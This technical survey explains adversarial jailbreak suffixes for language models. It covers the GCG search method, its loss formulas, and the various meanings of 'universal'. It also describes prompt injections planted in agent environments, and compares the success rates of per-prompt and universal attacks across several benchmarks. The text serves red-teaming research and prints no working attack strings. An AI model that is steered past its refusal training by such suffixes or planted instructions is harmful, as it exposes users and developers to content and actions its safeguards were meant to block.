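# Universal adversarial suffixes for language models, and how they compare with attacks made for a single prompt

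## What an adversarial suffix is and what makes one universal

An adversarial suffix is a string of text, found by automated search, that an attacker appends to a prompt to make a language model do something it would otherwise refuse or ignore. Most of these strings look like noise, with word fragments, stray brackets and bits of code. An attacker can tailor a suffix to a single prompt or search for a universal one, which is a fixed string that works even on prompts that weren't used in the search.

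A universal suffix saves the trouble of searching again for each new prompt. Several experiments also measured higher success for universal suffixes than for tailored ones, even though a tailored suffix should fit its prompt better. Explaining this result requires checking what each experiment held fixed and what it counted as a success.

### Tokens, refusals and two kinds of attack

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. A chatbot works the same way. Its chat template joins the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's message and any documents the model has fetched into one sequence, with special marker tokens to show where each part begins. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr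 (2026) point out in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that only these markers separate the parts. The model uses the same mechanism to process a sentence in somebody's email and a request from its user.

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) distinguishes two training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example conversations, some of which contain refusals. In preference optimization, the model is trained towards responses that human raters, or a stand-in for them, prefer. Some companies also add monitors that check the conversation and block harmful output before it reaches the user.

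A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. The user is the attacker and writes the whole message. In an indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim of a third party, who plants instructions in an email, web page or shared file that the model reads while working for the user. The usual target is an agent, a model that can call tools to send mail or move money. The planted instruction often asks for something an assistant ordinarily does, such as sending an email, and is a problem only because it didn't come from the user.

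### Fitting a suffix to one prompt

The idea of a reusable attack string is older than chatbots. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for short "triggers" that would make a model produce a chosen output when attached to any input from a dataset. They took the idea of universality from computer vision, where researchers had found single patterns of pixel changes that fooled a classifier on many images. In a test on a model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another, adding a single word cut accuracy from about 90% to under 1% on pairs where the second sentence did follow. Wallace and colleagues also explained that a trigger is useful to attackers because it requires no access to the model when it is used, and people with no skill can share it.

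Four years later Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, applied this kind of search to models with refusal training. Their method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), leaves the user's request unchanged and adds a block of tokens after it. The search chooses those tokens to raise or lower a score. Zou and colleagues argue against using the probability of a complete harmful answer as that score, because it would reward only one wording when many would do and would tie the string to a single request.

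Attackers look for a suffix that makes the model begin its reply with a chosen opening, called the target. If the request is for instructions on picking a lock, the target is something like "Sure, here is how to pick a lock". The intuition is that once a reply has begun by agreeing, the most likely continuation is the answer. The target repeats the request because a suffix that changed the request, such as one meaning "never mind, tell me a joke", could also make the model begin with "Sure".

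Write $u$ for the user's request, $s$ for the suffix, and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_H)$ for the tokens of the target opening. The loss is the negative log of the probability that the model produces that opening:

$$\mathcal{L}(s; u) = -\log p(y \mid u, s) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(y_i \mid u, s, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

A per-prompt attack, also called an instance-specific, single-task or individual attack, looks for the $s$ that makes this loss as small as possible for one $u$. The context after the bar is longer than the formula shows. *Claudini*, a 2026 study of methods in the GCG family, writes it out in full as the system prompt, chat template, user query and suffix, so a low loss applies only to that exact combination.

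It is also only a stand-in for what the attacker wants, because a model can open with "Sure" and refuse in the next sentence. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) saw this often enough to make it a separate category of failed attack in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*.

Minimizing the loss is hard because tokens are discrete, so they can't be adjusted by small amounts the way an image can. With a suffix of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 640,000 ways to change a single token, and scoring all of them at every step would take far too long. GCG uses gradients to narrow the search. It represents each suffix token as a vector with a 1 in the entry for that token and 0 everywhere else, then computes how the loss would respond to a small increase in each entry. This quickly estimates which replacement tokens might lower the loss at each position.

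The estimate is a linear approximation, and swapping a token is a large change, so GCG uses the estimate only to shortlist swaps. It then randomly samples a batch of single-token swaps from the shortlist, runs the model on each to get the true loss, and keeps the one with the lowest loss. It repeats the process from the new string. An earlier method called AutoPrompt was nearly the same, but it chose one position before each round and tried swaps only there. GCG considers swaps at every position in each round, and Zou and colleagues found that this small change made the attack much more effective.

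The procedure does not guarantee the best possible suffix. At each step it takes the best swap from a random sample, so a different random seed can produce a different suffix. In any comparison, "the suffix made for this prompt" therefore means the one that a particular search found.

Researchers still build on GCG. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) keeps a GCG-style optimizer and changes only which of many short runs it continues. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) also varies whether the adversarial string goes before or after the request.

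### One suffix for many prompts

The multi-prompt version changes the objective very little. Take $N$ requests $u_1, \dots, u_N$, each with its own target opening, and search for one suffix that makes the total loss small:

$$\min_{s} \; \sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(s; u_j)$$

At each step, GCG computes the gradient for every prompt, limits the size of each gradient so that no single prompt dominates, and adds them up. It uses the sum to make one shortlist of candidate swaps for all the prompts. It then picks the swap with the lowest total loss across the prompts, so it can choose one that lowers the loss on five prompts and slightly raises it on a sixth.

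Zou and colleagues begin the search with only the first prompt. They add the next prompt's loss to the sum each time the current suffix works on all the prompts already included. They report that this worked better than optimizing on the full set from the start. The sum can also include losses from several models, and their gradients can be added directly as long as the models split text into the same tokens.

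Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) use one formula for both per-prompt and universal attacks in *TROPT*, a software toolkit for this kind of search. The search minimizes the loss for one string, summed over $N$ contexts, each made up of the text before and after the string. With $N = 1$ this is a per-prompt attack, and with $N > 1$ it is the usual way to make a universal one. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) gives the same pair of objectives. According to Ben-Tov and colleagues, optimizing one string on $n$ requests takes about as much computation as $n$ separate single-request runs.

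Whether a suffix is universal depends on how well it works on new prompts, not on how it was found. A multi-prompt search may produce a suffix that fails on the next request, and a single-prompt search may produce one that works on dozens of others.

### Instructions, documents and models

Let $S(s; u, d, m)$ stand for the success of string $s$ when the user's instruction is $u$, the surrounding text is $d$ and the model is $m$. If the model always picks its most probable token, $S$ is 1 or 0. If it samples, $S$ is a probability. The surrounding text includes the system prompt. In a prompt injection, it also includes the email or page around the planted string and anything else the agent has read.

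A string can carry over to new instructions, new surroundings or new models. Carrying over to a new model has a name of its own, transfer, and the model that served for the search is then the source model, the other one the target model. Each kind of attack leaves a different part of the situation open while the search runs:

| Attack | Instruction $u$ | Surrounding text $d$ | Model $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
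| Per-prompt jailbreak | fixed | fixed | fixed |
| Universal jailbreak | open | fixed | fixed |
| Universal jailbreak with transfer | open | often hidden | open |
| Single-task injection | fixed | fixed | fixed |
| Task-universal injection | open | open | fixed |
| Task-universal injection with transfer | open | open | open |

"Fixed" in the last column covers both white-box and black-box access. GCG needs white-box access, which means access to the model's weights and gradients. A black-box attacker sees only the model's answers but can still tune a string against one particular model by trial and error.

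"Open" means different things in jailbreaking and prompt injection. A jailbreaker types the request that precedes the suffix. A universal string is a convenience in that case, because with enough computing time and access to the model, the jailbreaker could search for a new suffix for each request. Someone who plants text in a web page can't do this, because the user's task does not exist when the text is planted and the attacker will probably never learn what it was. Single-task injection, in which Hofer and colleagues let the attacker know the exact user task and the state of the environment, is closer to an upper bound than to a common situation.

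In a jailbreak the harmful request is $u$ itself, whereas in an injection the attacker has a separate goal, such as "forward this file to that address", which is written into the planted text. Hofer and colleagues place optimized tokens before and after a plainly worded goal. Their task-universal attack optimizes one shared pair of these wrappers over many user tasks and many goals. In the notation above, the goal is part of $d$ and the wrappers are $s$.

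### Most prompts or every prompt

We can extend $S$ to many prompts by taking its average or its minimum. The average, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_j S(s; u_j, d, m)$, is the universality score that Ben-Tov and colleagues use, and every suffix has one, high or low. The minimum, $\min_j S(s; u_j, d, m)$, is high only if the suffix works on every prompt. Wallace and colleagues describe their triggers as working on "any input", but they optimize an average.

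If a suffix works on 90% of requests and its failures are independent, the chance that it works on all ten requests in a list is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. For a list of five, the chance is 59%.

The objectives also favour different strings. Hofer and colleagues write the task-universal goal as a sum of probabilities, while GCG minimizes a sum of negative logarithms. (Their own GCG runs also minimize an average loss.) Suppose one string produces the target openings for two prompts with probabilities 0.9 and 0.01, and another does so with probabilities 0.4 and 0.4. The sum of probabilities favours the first string, 0.91 against 0.80. The sum of logarithms favours the second, because it is equivalent to comparing products, 0.009 against 0.16. The logarithmic loss therefore tends to favour strings that work to some degree on every prompt, and much of the search can go towards improving the result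 on one difficult prompt.

OpenAI's bug bounties apply the strict standard in practice. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for one prompt that would get GPT-5 to answer all ten of a set of biology and chemistry safety questions, each from a clean chat. It offered $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten using several prompts. The smaller prize required only that each question have some prompt that works on it, which is a weaker requirement than one prompt working on all ten. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the one-prompt rule with five questions, and in July OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000.

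### Who means what by "universal"

"Universal" has no settled meaning, so readers can easily think two papers conflict when they are measuring different things. Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025) use the term most clearly in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, where a universal attack works across prompts and a transfer attack works across models. Meade and colleagues use "universal" in their title to mean across models. They found that suffixes optimized on one model often failed on another. They also report that, on models with only supervised fine-tuning, most suffixes carried over well to unfamiliar requests, so those suffixes were universal in Huang's sense but not in Meade's. Hofer and colleagues use the word to mean across tasks, with the user instruction, document and goal all changing together.

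People who test companies' safeguards use "universal" in yet another way. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach that reliably gets detailed harmful information on "the vast majority of queries in a specific domain". The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses the term for an attack that works on a range of malicious requests for a given model, so the attack need not transfer to other models. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on this kind of testing, Davies contrasts a reusable recipe with a single toxic remark. The worry behind all three is that a novice could use such an attack to get the dozens of correct answers in a row needed to carry out a dangerous process.

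Sharma and colleagues allow an "approach" to be automated, so a procedure that rewrites each question in its own way would qualify, even without a fixed string. In suffix research, that could count as a per-prompt attack run many times by one method. A safety team that announces a universal jailbreak may therefore not have found anything like a universal suffix.

### Counting successes

The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. The judge can be a person, a rule or another model, and the choice affects the measured rate. A simple string-matching rule searches for stock refusal phrases and counts everything else as a success, including rambling or useless replies. Meade and colleagues thought the string matching in earlier work was too brittle, so they used Llama Guard, a classifier that labels each response harmful or harmless.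 Ben-Tov and colleagues used a classifier that grades responses from 0 to 1, and counted scores of 0.65 and above as success, 0.35 and below as failure, and anything between as borderline. Sharma and colleagues checked each answer against a list of technical details that a useful one would contain.

Attack success is easier to verify for agents. Hofer and colleagues ran their tests in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace with email, banking, travel and messaging tools, where code checks the end state to see whether the message was sent or the money was transferred. This let them measure the accuracy of an AI judge that guided one of their search methods and saw only the agent's first response. The judge flagged every real success, but only 52.3% of the successes it flagged against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, were real, and only 29.4% of those against GPT-5. Using it to compute the ASR would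 have nearly doubled the rate for Qwen and more than tripled it for GPT-5.

Testing whether a suffix is universal also requires held-out prompts, which are not used in the search. Zou and colleagues optimized a suffix on 25 harmful requests from their benchmark, AdvBench, and tested it on 100 others. This test is stronger the more those 100 requests differ from the original 25. AdvBench is repetitive, though. Meade and colleagues counted 25 instructions containing the word "bomb", so they used a smaller, more varied subset. Hofer and colleagues set a harder test by optimizing on tasks from three AgentDojo domains and holding out the fourth, travel booking.

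Choosing a winner can leak information in the same way. Huang and colleagues made one suffix for each of 50 requests and tried every suffix on every request, which fills a 50-by-50 grid of hits and misses. Three success rates come out of it:

$$\text{individual} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} S(s_i; u_i) \qquad \text{average universal} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j} S(s_j; u_i) \qquad \text{best universal} = \max_{j} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} S(s_j; u_i)$$

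The individual rate uses only the diagonal, where each suffix is tested on the request it came from. The average universal rate uses the whole grid, as if the attacker drew a suffix at random, and the best universal rate uses the suffix that succeeds on the most requests. Because researchers choose that suffix after seeing all the results, part of its lead may be luck that would not carry over to new requests. Huang and colleagues also tested on held-out requests, but the caution applies wherever a paper reports only the best of many suffixes.

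Some models answer harmful requests even without a suffix. Meade and colleagues found that Koala-7B, an open model from 2023, gave harmful answers to 32% of the AdvBench requests they tested without a suffix, while Llama-2-7B-Chat gave none. An ASR of 40% would therefore be a weak result on Koala but a strong one on Llama. To account for this, they report the difference between the rates with and without the suffix, which they call ΔASR, and set negative values to zero. Subtracting the baseline is sensible, but setting negative values to zero is more debatable because it hides any suffix that makes a model refuse more often and makes an average over several suffixes a little too high.

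Any strange text might disrupt a model's behavior, so a plain baseline is not enough to show that the search helped. The attack also has to be compared with an unoptimized string of similar length. Ben-Tov and colleagues used random words and characters, as well as a row of exclamation marks. Hofer and colleagues surrounded the attacker's goal with as many random tokens as GCG was allowed, and separately tried the goal as a bare command. The bare command succeeded about a quarter of the time in AgentDojo's messaging domain and almost never in its office and travel domains, so optimization can account for much of an attack success rate in one domain and little of the same rate in another.

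## What theory says about one string for all prompts against one string for each

An attacker who can pick a new string for every prompt can also pick the same string every time. The best universal string can therefore tie with the best per-prompt strings but never beat them. To prove it, hold the model and the surrounding text fixed, and write $S(s; u_i)$ for the success of string $s$ on prompt $u_i$. No string does better on a prompt than the best string for that prompt. Averaging this over all $N$ prompts, and then choosing the $s$ with the highest average, gives the result:

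$$S(s; u_i) \le \max_{s'} S(s'; u_i) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } i$$

$$\max_{s} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} S(s; u_i) \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \max_{s'} S(s'; u_i)$$

The two sides are equal when a single string is best for every prompt.

The inequality compares the best possible strings. It applies to the strings that two searches return only if both searches reach their optimum and choose from the same set of strings. For example, a 40-token universal suffix could beat a 20-token per-prompt one. Huang and colleagues likewise write that a universal suffix could not beat optimal per-prompt suffixes on the model used for the search.

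A universal suffix could beat a suffix made for a single prompt even if no search had failed, because the loss is only a proxy for success. The string with the lowest loss on a prompt could make the model agree and then refuse, while a universal suffix with a slightly higher loss gets a full answer.

We also have little reason to expect a search to find the best prompt. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that finding the best prompt made of discrete tokens is NP-hard, even for a single query with a single desired answer. This means no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. The proof constructs a language model for which finding a good prompt amounts to solving a logic puzzle. It is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that any particular chatbot is hard to search.

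### A worked example

Take three prompts and four suffixes. Three of the suffixes are specialists, and the fourth is a generalist:

| Suffix | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Specialist B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Specialist C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Generalist | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If both searches are perfect, the per-prompt attacker uses each specialist on its own prompt and averages 0.9, while the universal attacker uses the generalist and averages 0.6.

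Now suppose the per-prompt search finds its specialist only half the time and otherwise returns a string that scores 0.1. Its average falls to $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$, below the generalist's 0.6. The per-prompt search has to find its specialist more than 62.5% of the time to beat that score. Running it twice on each prompt and keeping the better string would raise its average to 0.7, so the result depends on how many attempts each search gets.

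The universal search can also fail. Suppose it finds the generalist, which scores 0.6, with probability $q$ and otherwise returns a string that scores 0.1. Its average score is then $0.1 + 0.5q$, compared with $0.1 + 0.8p$ for a per-prompt search that succeeds with probability $p$. The universal attack has the higher average only when $q$ is more than 1.6 times $p$.

Hofer and colleagues found that whether single-task or universal attacks succeeded more often depended on the quality of the search. They used TAP, a black-box method in which one language model writes and revises injections against another. When GPT-5-mini wrote the injections, single-task attacks on Qwen3-4B succeeded 36.6% of the time and universal ones 10.7%. With GPT-5, the rates were 44.6% and 45.2%.

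Universal suffixes did clearly better in other experiments, including those of Huang and colleagues and *FlipJev* (2026), where the two searches had different budgets. These results don't contradict the inequality, which holds within a fixed pool of strings however bad the searches were. An attacker who tries all 50 suffixes on each request and keeps whichever works can't do worse than one who uses the best single suffix on every request. A universal suffix can do better when each request is tried only with the suffix made for it.

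### How far the working strings overlap

For a real model, the ideal gap depends on how much the sets of working strings overlap across prompts. Suppose 1% of all strings work on each of five prompts. If the five sets are independent, the share that works on all five is $0.01^5$, or one in ten billion. If the same strings work on every prompt, the share is still 1% and the universal attacker loses nothing. If each added prompt rules out half of the strings that worked on all the earlier ones, about one in 1,600 works on all five.

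A universal suffix could exist even if the sets of suffixes that work on different prompts overlapped only by chance. Suppose one suffix in a hundred works on any given prompt, so that one in ten billion works on all of five prompts. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{90}$ suffixes of 20 tokens, so about $10^{80}$ would work on all five. The expected number would fall below one only after about 45 prompts. Such suffixes would be hard to find, since random guessing would take about ten billion tries for five prompts, compared with a hundred for one.

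If the sets of strings that work on each prompt were independent, a suffix that worked on 25 prompts would have the same 1% chance of working on the next one as any other string. Success on held-out prompts is therefore evidence that the sets overlap more than they would by chance. Ben-Tov and colleagues' finding that some suffixes are far more universal than others is also evidence of this, because with independent sets nearly every suffix would work on close to 1% of a long list of prompts.

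### Why a shared string is harder to search for

A universal search has to lower the combined loss of many prompts with one string. When a search sums the prompts' gradients, as GCG and the method in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) do, gradients that point in opposite directions partly cancel. A token swap that lowers the loss by 0.5 on one prompt and raises it by 0.45 on another lowers the total by only 0.05, so the search prefers a swap that lowers the loss by 0.05 on both. The search can end up at a string where no single swap lowers the total loss, even though for each prompt alone some swap would lower the loss.

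*DRIFT* (2026) measured such a conflict for images. The attack optimizes one visual patch to disrupt a robot-control model at several steps of its computation. When the attack simply summed the gradients, the patch succeeded 92% of the time with three target steps, 77% with five and 14.9% with ten. Removing the conflicting parts of the gradients raised these rates to 100%, 100% and 30.9%. These numbers don't apply directly to suffixes, because the conflict was between steps rather than prompts.

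*Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* (2023) found that, when optimizing a single perturbation to work on many images, small batches made the gradients vanish and large batches led to poor local optima.

The computation needed for each step also grows roughly in proportion to the number of prompts. Hofer and colleagues found that a universal GCG run on 18 cases took about 14 times as long as a single-task run. With the same computing time, a universal search on 25 prompts can therefore take only about a twenty-fifth as many steps as a search on one prompt.

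The target openings differ too, so a universal suffix has to produce a different sentence for each request. The attack in *Sockpuppetting* (2026) requires the model's most probable output to match each prompt's own target. Twenty tokens can hold about 300 bits, too few to store 25 unrelated sentences, so the suffix has to trigger a general behavior, such as agreeing and repeating the request. Hofer and colleagues give a similar explanation for agents, where the details the attack needs are usually already in the model's context and the injected string only has to make the model use them.

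A longer string gives an attacker more tokens to choose, but it can also reduce the request's effect on the model's output. Yu and colleagues proved that when a prompt is much longer than the answer, a model is almost equally likely to give a particular answer to any two queries of the same length that end in the same token. If 25 such queries need 25 different answers, the average loss can't fall much below $\ln 25$, or about 3.2, which corresponds to a typical probability of 1 in 25 for each correct answer. The theorem applies to very long prompts placed before the query, so it doesn't directly limit a 20-token suffix.

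### Learning from a few prompts

Even a suffix that works on every training prompt may have been fitted to those prompts. Statistical learning theory limits how much worse it can do on new prompts drawn at random from the same source. Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, apply a standard bound to discrete prompts. For a single string of $L$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $|V|$, tested on $n$ examples, it is

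$$R(s) \le r(s) + \sqrt{\frac{L \ln |V| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $r(s)$ is the failure rate on the training prompts, $R(s)$ is the rate on the whole distribution, and the bound holds with probability $1 - \delta$ for all strings at once.

With 20 tokens, a vocabulary of 32,000, 25 training prompts and 95% confidence, the square root in the bound is about 2.05. A failure rate can't exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing, even for a suffix that worked on all 25 prompts. Any guarantee would take at least 106 prompts, and bringing the square root down to 0.1 would take about 10,500.

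Yu and colleagues showed that the number of examples needed in the worst case does grow in proportion to the length of the string, so the looseness isn't only an artefact of the proof. They constructed a model and a distribution where some string fits its training sample but fails almost everywhere else. For a 20-token string and the same vocabulary, their formula shows that this can happen with as many as 48 examples and a gap of 90 percentage points. Twenty-five prompts are therefore too few for a guarantee that covers every possible model. If suffixes found on 25 prompts still work on other prompts, the reason must be some property of real models or the similarity of the prompts.

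Akinwande and colleagues get stronger guarantees by giving likely strings more weight. They replace $L \ln |V|$ with the negative log of the probability a language model assigns to the prompt, plus small corrections. For prompts used to classify ImageNet images, this gave an error bound of 32%, within six percentage points of the measured error.

Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, found that such bounds are still uninformative with fewer than about 1,000 examples. They made the weighting more specific by first telling the language model what the task was. For the prompt "Is this hate speech?", the bound on the error was then 47%, and the test error was 11%. A longer prompt, optimized only for accuracy, did better on the training data but had a test error of 14% and a bound above 100%.

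This weighting improves the bound much more for ordinary English prompts than for GCG suffixes. A language model gives most strings of word fragments and brackets a very low probability, so the weighting improves their bound little and can make it worse. A readable universal suffix would get a better guarantee, but it wouldn't necessarily succeed more often.

### The geometry of universal perturbations

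Researchers first developed a detailed theory of universal attacks for image classifiers, where an attacker slightly changes the pixels. An image with $d$ pixel values is a point in $d$-dimensional space, and a classifier divides that space into regions with different labels. The smallest change that fools the classifier on an image $x$ is the shortest step $r(x)$ across a boundary. A universal perturbation is a single step $v$ that takes most images across a boundary.

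In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found perturbations that each changed the labels of many unseen images, from 78% to 94% depending on the classifier. On one network, a universal perturbation about 4% as long as a typical image fooled the network on 85% of images, compared with 10% for a random perturbation of the same length. If the decision boundaries near different images had unrelated orientations, the best universal perturbation would have to be about as long as a random one that works, which is at least ten times the length they used.

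To look for a shared pattern, they computed $r(x)$ for many images and found that most of these steps lay close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the image space. A random step within a 100-dimensional subspace of this kind fooled the network on 38% of new images. This would explain why they needed few training images. With 500, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 classes, they could fool a classifier on more than 30% of unseen images.

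A year later Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, turned this into two theorems. The first treats the boundary near each image as flat and sets the length of every $r(x)$ to 1. If these steps all lie in an $m$-dimensional subspace, there is a universal direction of length at most

$$\|v\| \le \frac{\sqrt{e\,m}}{\delta}$$

such that adding or subtracting it changes the label for at least a share $1 - \delta$ of images. Universality therefore costs a factor of about $\sqrt{m}$ in length, against about $\sqrt{d}$ for random noise. For a linear classifier with 1,000 classes, $m$ is 999 and the factor is about 32, while for random noise on an image with 150,000 values it is almost 390. Deep networks have a larger $m$, and the flat theory doesn't fully explain how vulnerable they are.

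The second theorem covers curved boundaries. If the boundary bends around an image, a step sideways can cross it sooner than if the boundary were flat. When the boundary curves this way for most images along most directions in a shared $m$-dimensional subspace, with curvature at least $\kappa$, there is a universal perturbation of length roughly $\kappa^{-1}/\sqrt{m} + \kappa^{-1/2}$, which shrinks as the curvature grows.

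Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this by using 100 images to estimate the directions in which a small network's decision boundary curves. Random steps in those directions fooled the network on nearly 85% of unseen images. Their earlier algorithm fooled it about as often but needed at least 2,000 training images.

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, found that networks also use these directions to tell classes apart, so suppressing them would reduce accuracy. Adding a faint diamond pattern to a picture of a deer made one network label it a frog, and the same pattern pushed other images towards "frog" almost regardless of their content. They also note that universal perturbations are typically much larger than those made for one image. For images, this larger size is the disadvantage of universal attacks that the inequality predicts.

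Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, criticized the curvature theory because its conditions are hard to check in practice. Their own bound, for two-class classifiers, uses two quantities that researchers can estimate from held-out data. The first is the margin, the classifier's score divided by the length of its gradient, which roughly measures the distance to the boundary. The second is how well the attack direction aligns with the gradients. A shared direction fools the classifier on many images when many margins are small and the alignment is good.

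### What carries over to text

The theorems themselves don't apply to suffixes, because they concern small steps in a continuous space, whereas a suffix adds new tokens and leaves the request unchanged. A suffix has no natural equivalent of a step's length to keep small, and it can't be subtracted. An attacker also can't sample a random point in a subspace, because most such points don't correspond to any string.

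The more general ideas carry over to language models. Universal attacks are easy when different inputs share a weakness. A few training examples can then reveal it, and the attack succeeds first on inputs close to the decision boundary. In a language model, the shared weakness would have to be in the internal activations, since two requests with few words in common can still trigger the same refusal. There is evidence of something like this in chat models.

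A shared weakness inside one model doesn't have to exist in the same form in another. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) considers two networks that compute the same function but arrange their activations differently. Any change to the input affects both equally, but a change made directly to one network's activations generally doesn't work on the other. If the arrangements differ by a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions, the same activation change typically has about 1% of its original effect on the second network. A suffix is part of the input, so it can in principle work on both, but real models don't compute identical functions.

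A simple model connects the geometry to the inequality. Suppose a chatbot answers a request $u$ once an internal score has risen by at least $m(u)$, and a suffix $s$ raises that score by $g(s)$ for every request. The suffix with the largest $g$ is then the best one for every prompt, and the two sides of the inequality are equal. A per-prompt search that stops at its first success would find only a weak suffix for an easy request and a stronger one for a hard request. Suffixes made for hard requests would therefore work on easy ones, but those made for easy requests would often fail on hard ones. The more a suffix's effect depends on the request it follows, the more a per-prompt attacker can gain in principle.

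## Experiments that build both kinds of suffix for the same model

Researchers have directly compared per-prompt and universal jailbreak suffixes several times since 2023 by running both searches against the same model and counting the successes. Their results differ on which kind does better.

### GCG on two models

Zou and colleagues built both kinds of suffix in the paper that introduced GCG. They attacked Vicuna-7B, a small open model trained on ChatGPT's responses, and Llama-2-7B-Chat, another small open model that Meta had trained much more heavily to refuse harmful requests. For the per-prompt test, they made a separate suffix for each of the first 100 requests in AdvBench. For the universal test, they made one suffix using 25 requests, then tried it on those 25 and on 100 held-out ones. They counted a response as a success if the model made a reasonable attempt at the task. Deciding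 this sometimes took human judgment. They tested AutoPrompt, an older search method, in the same way.

| Model and search | Per-prompt | Universal, training requests | Universal, held-out requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, GCG | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Vicuna-7B, AutoPrompt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG | 56% | 88% | 84% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, AutoPrompt | 45% | 36% | 35% |

Vicuna is too easy to attack for the comparison to mean much. On Llama-2, GCG's universal suffix had a success rate on held-out requests 28 points higher than that of the suffixes made for individual requests. With 100 requests in each test, the standard error of that difference is about six points, so the choice of requests is unlikely to explain it. But the result comes from a single universal suffix, and another random seed could have produced a better or worse one.

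The AutoPrompt rows show that how universal suffixes compare with per-prompt ones depends heavily on the search method. On the same model, AutoPrompt's universal suffix did 10 points worse than its per-prompt suffixes, a gap that could be chance, whereas GCG's universal suffix did much better than its per-prompt ones.

Every search ran for 500 steps, but one universal step can take as much computation as 25 per-prompt steps. The universal suffix therefore took the equivalent of up to 12,500 per-prompt steps, against 500 for each per-prompt suffix. The per-prompt test needed 100 suffixes, or 50,000 steps, which is at least four times the computation used for the universal suffix. An attacker with 100 requests would have used less computation and had more successes with the universal suffix, although each per-prompt suffix received far less computation than the universal one.

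### GCG on nineteen models

In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) ran both forms of GCG on many more models. The benchmark has 510 harmful requests, 400 of them text only. Those 400 consist of 200 standard requests like the ones in AdvBench, 100 that come with a passage of context, and 100 that ask for copyrighted text.

A fine-tuned Llama 2 model judged most of the responses and agreed with human labels 93.2% of the time. For copyrighted text, a program checked whether the response contained the actual work. HarmBench separates validation requests from test requests to stop researchers from tuning a method on the test set. The search itself can still use the test requests, so the multi-prompt rates are more comparable to Zou and colleagues' training column than to their held-out column.

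These are the success rates on all 400 text requests:

| Model | Per-prompt GCG | Multi-prompt GCG | Per-prompt lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 32.5% | 21.2% | 11.3 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 30.0% | 11.3% | 18.7 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 37.5% | 10.8% | 26.7 |
| Vicuna 7B | 65.5% | 61.5% | 4.0 |
| Vicuna 13B | 67.0% | 61.3% | 5.7 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 61.5% | 40.7% | 20.8 |
| Baichuan 2 13B | 62.3% | 52.4% | 9.9 |
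| Qwen 7B Chat | 59.2% | 52.5% | 6.7 |
| Qwen 14B Chat | 62.9% | 54.3% | 8.6 |
| Koala 7B | 60.5% | 54.2% | 6.3 |
| Koala 13B | 61.8% | 56.4% | 5.4 |
| Orca 2 7B | 46.0% | 38.7% | 7.3 |
| Orca 2 13B | 50.7% | 30.3% | 20.4 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 57.5% | 61.6% | −4.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 69.8% | 63.6% | 6.2 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 66.3% | 54.6% | 11.7 |
| Starling 7B | 66.0% | 61.9% | 4.1 |
| Zephyr 7B | 69.5% | 62.5% | 7.0 |
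| R2D2 | 5.5% | 4.9% | 0.6 |
| Average | 54.3% | 45.0% | 9.3 |

The per-prompt attack succeeded more often than the shared suffix on 18 of the 19 models. The exception was SOLAR, which had no specific safety training, though it does refuse some requests. It complied with 61.3% of the test requests without a suffix, so the shared suffix made almost no difference, and the per-prompt suffixes made it slightly less compliant. Neither attack had much success against R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues trained specifically to resist GCG.

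A shared suffix can also make a model less likely to comply. Orca 2 13B complied with 44.0% of the standard requests without a suffix, but only 28.8% with the shared one. The per-prompt suffixes raised the rate to 58.0%.

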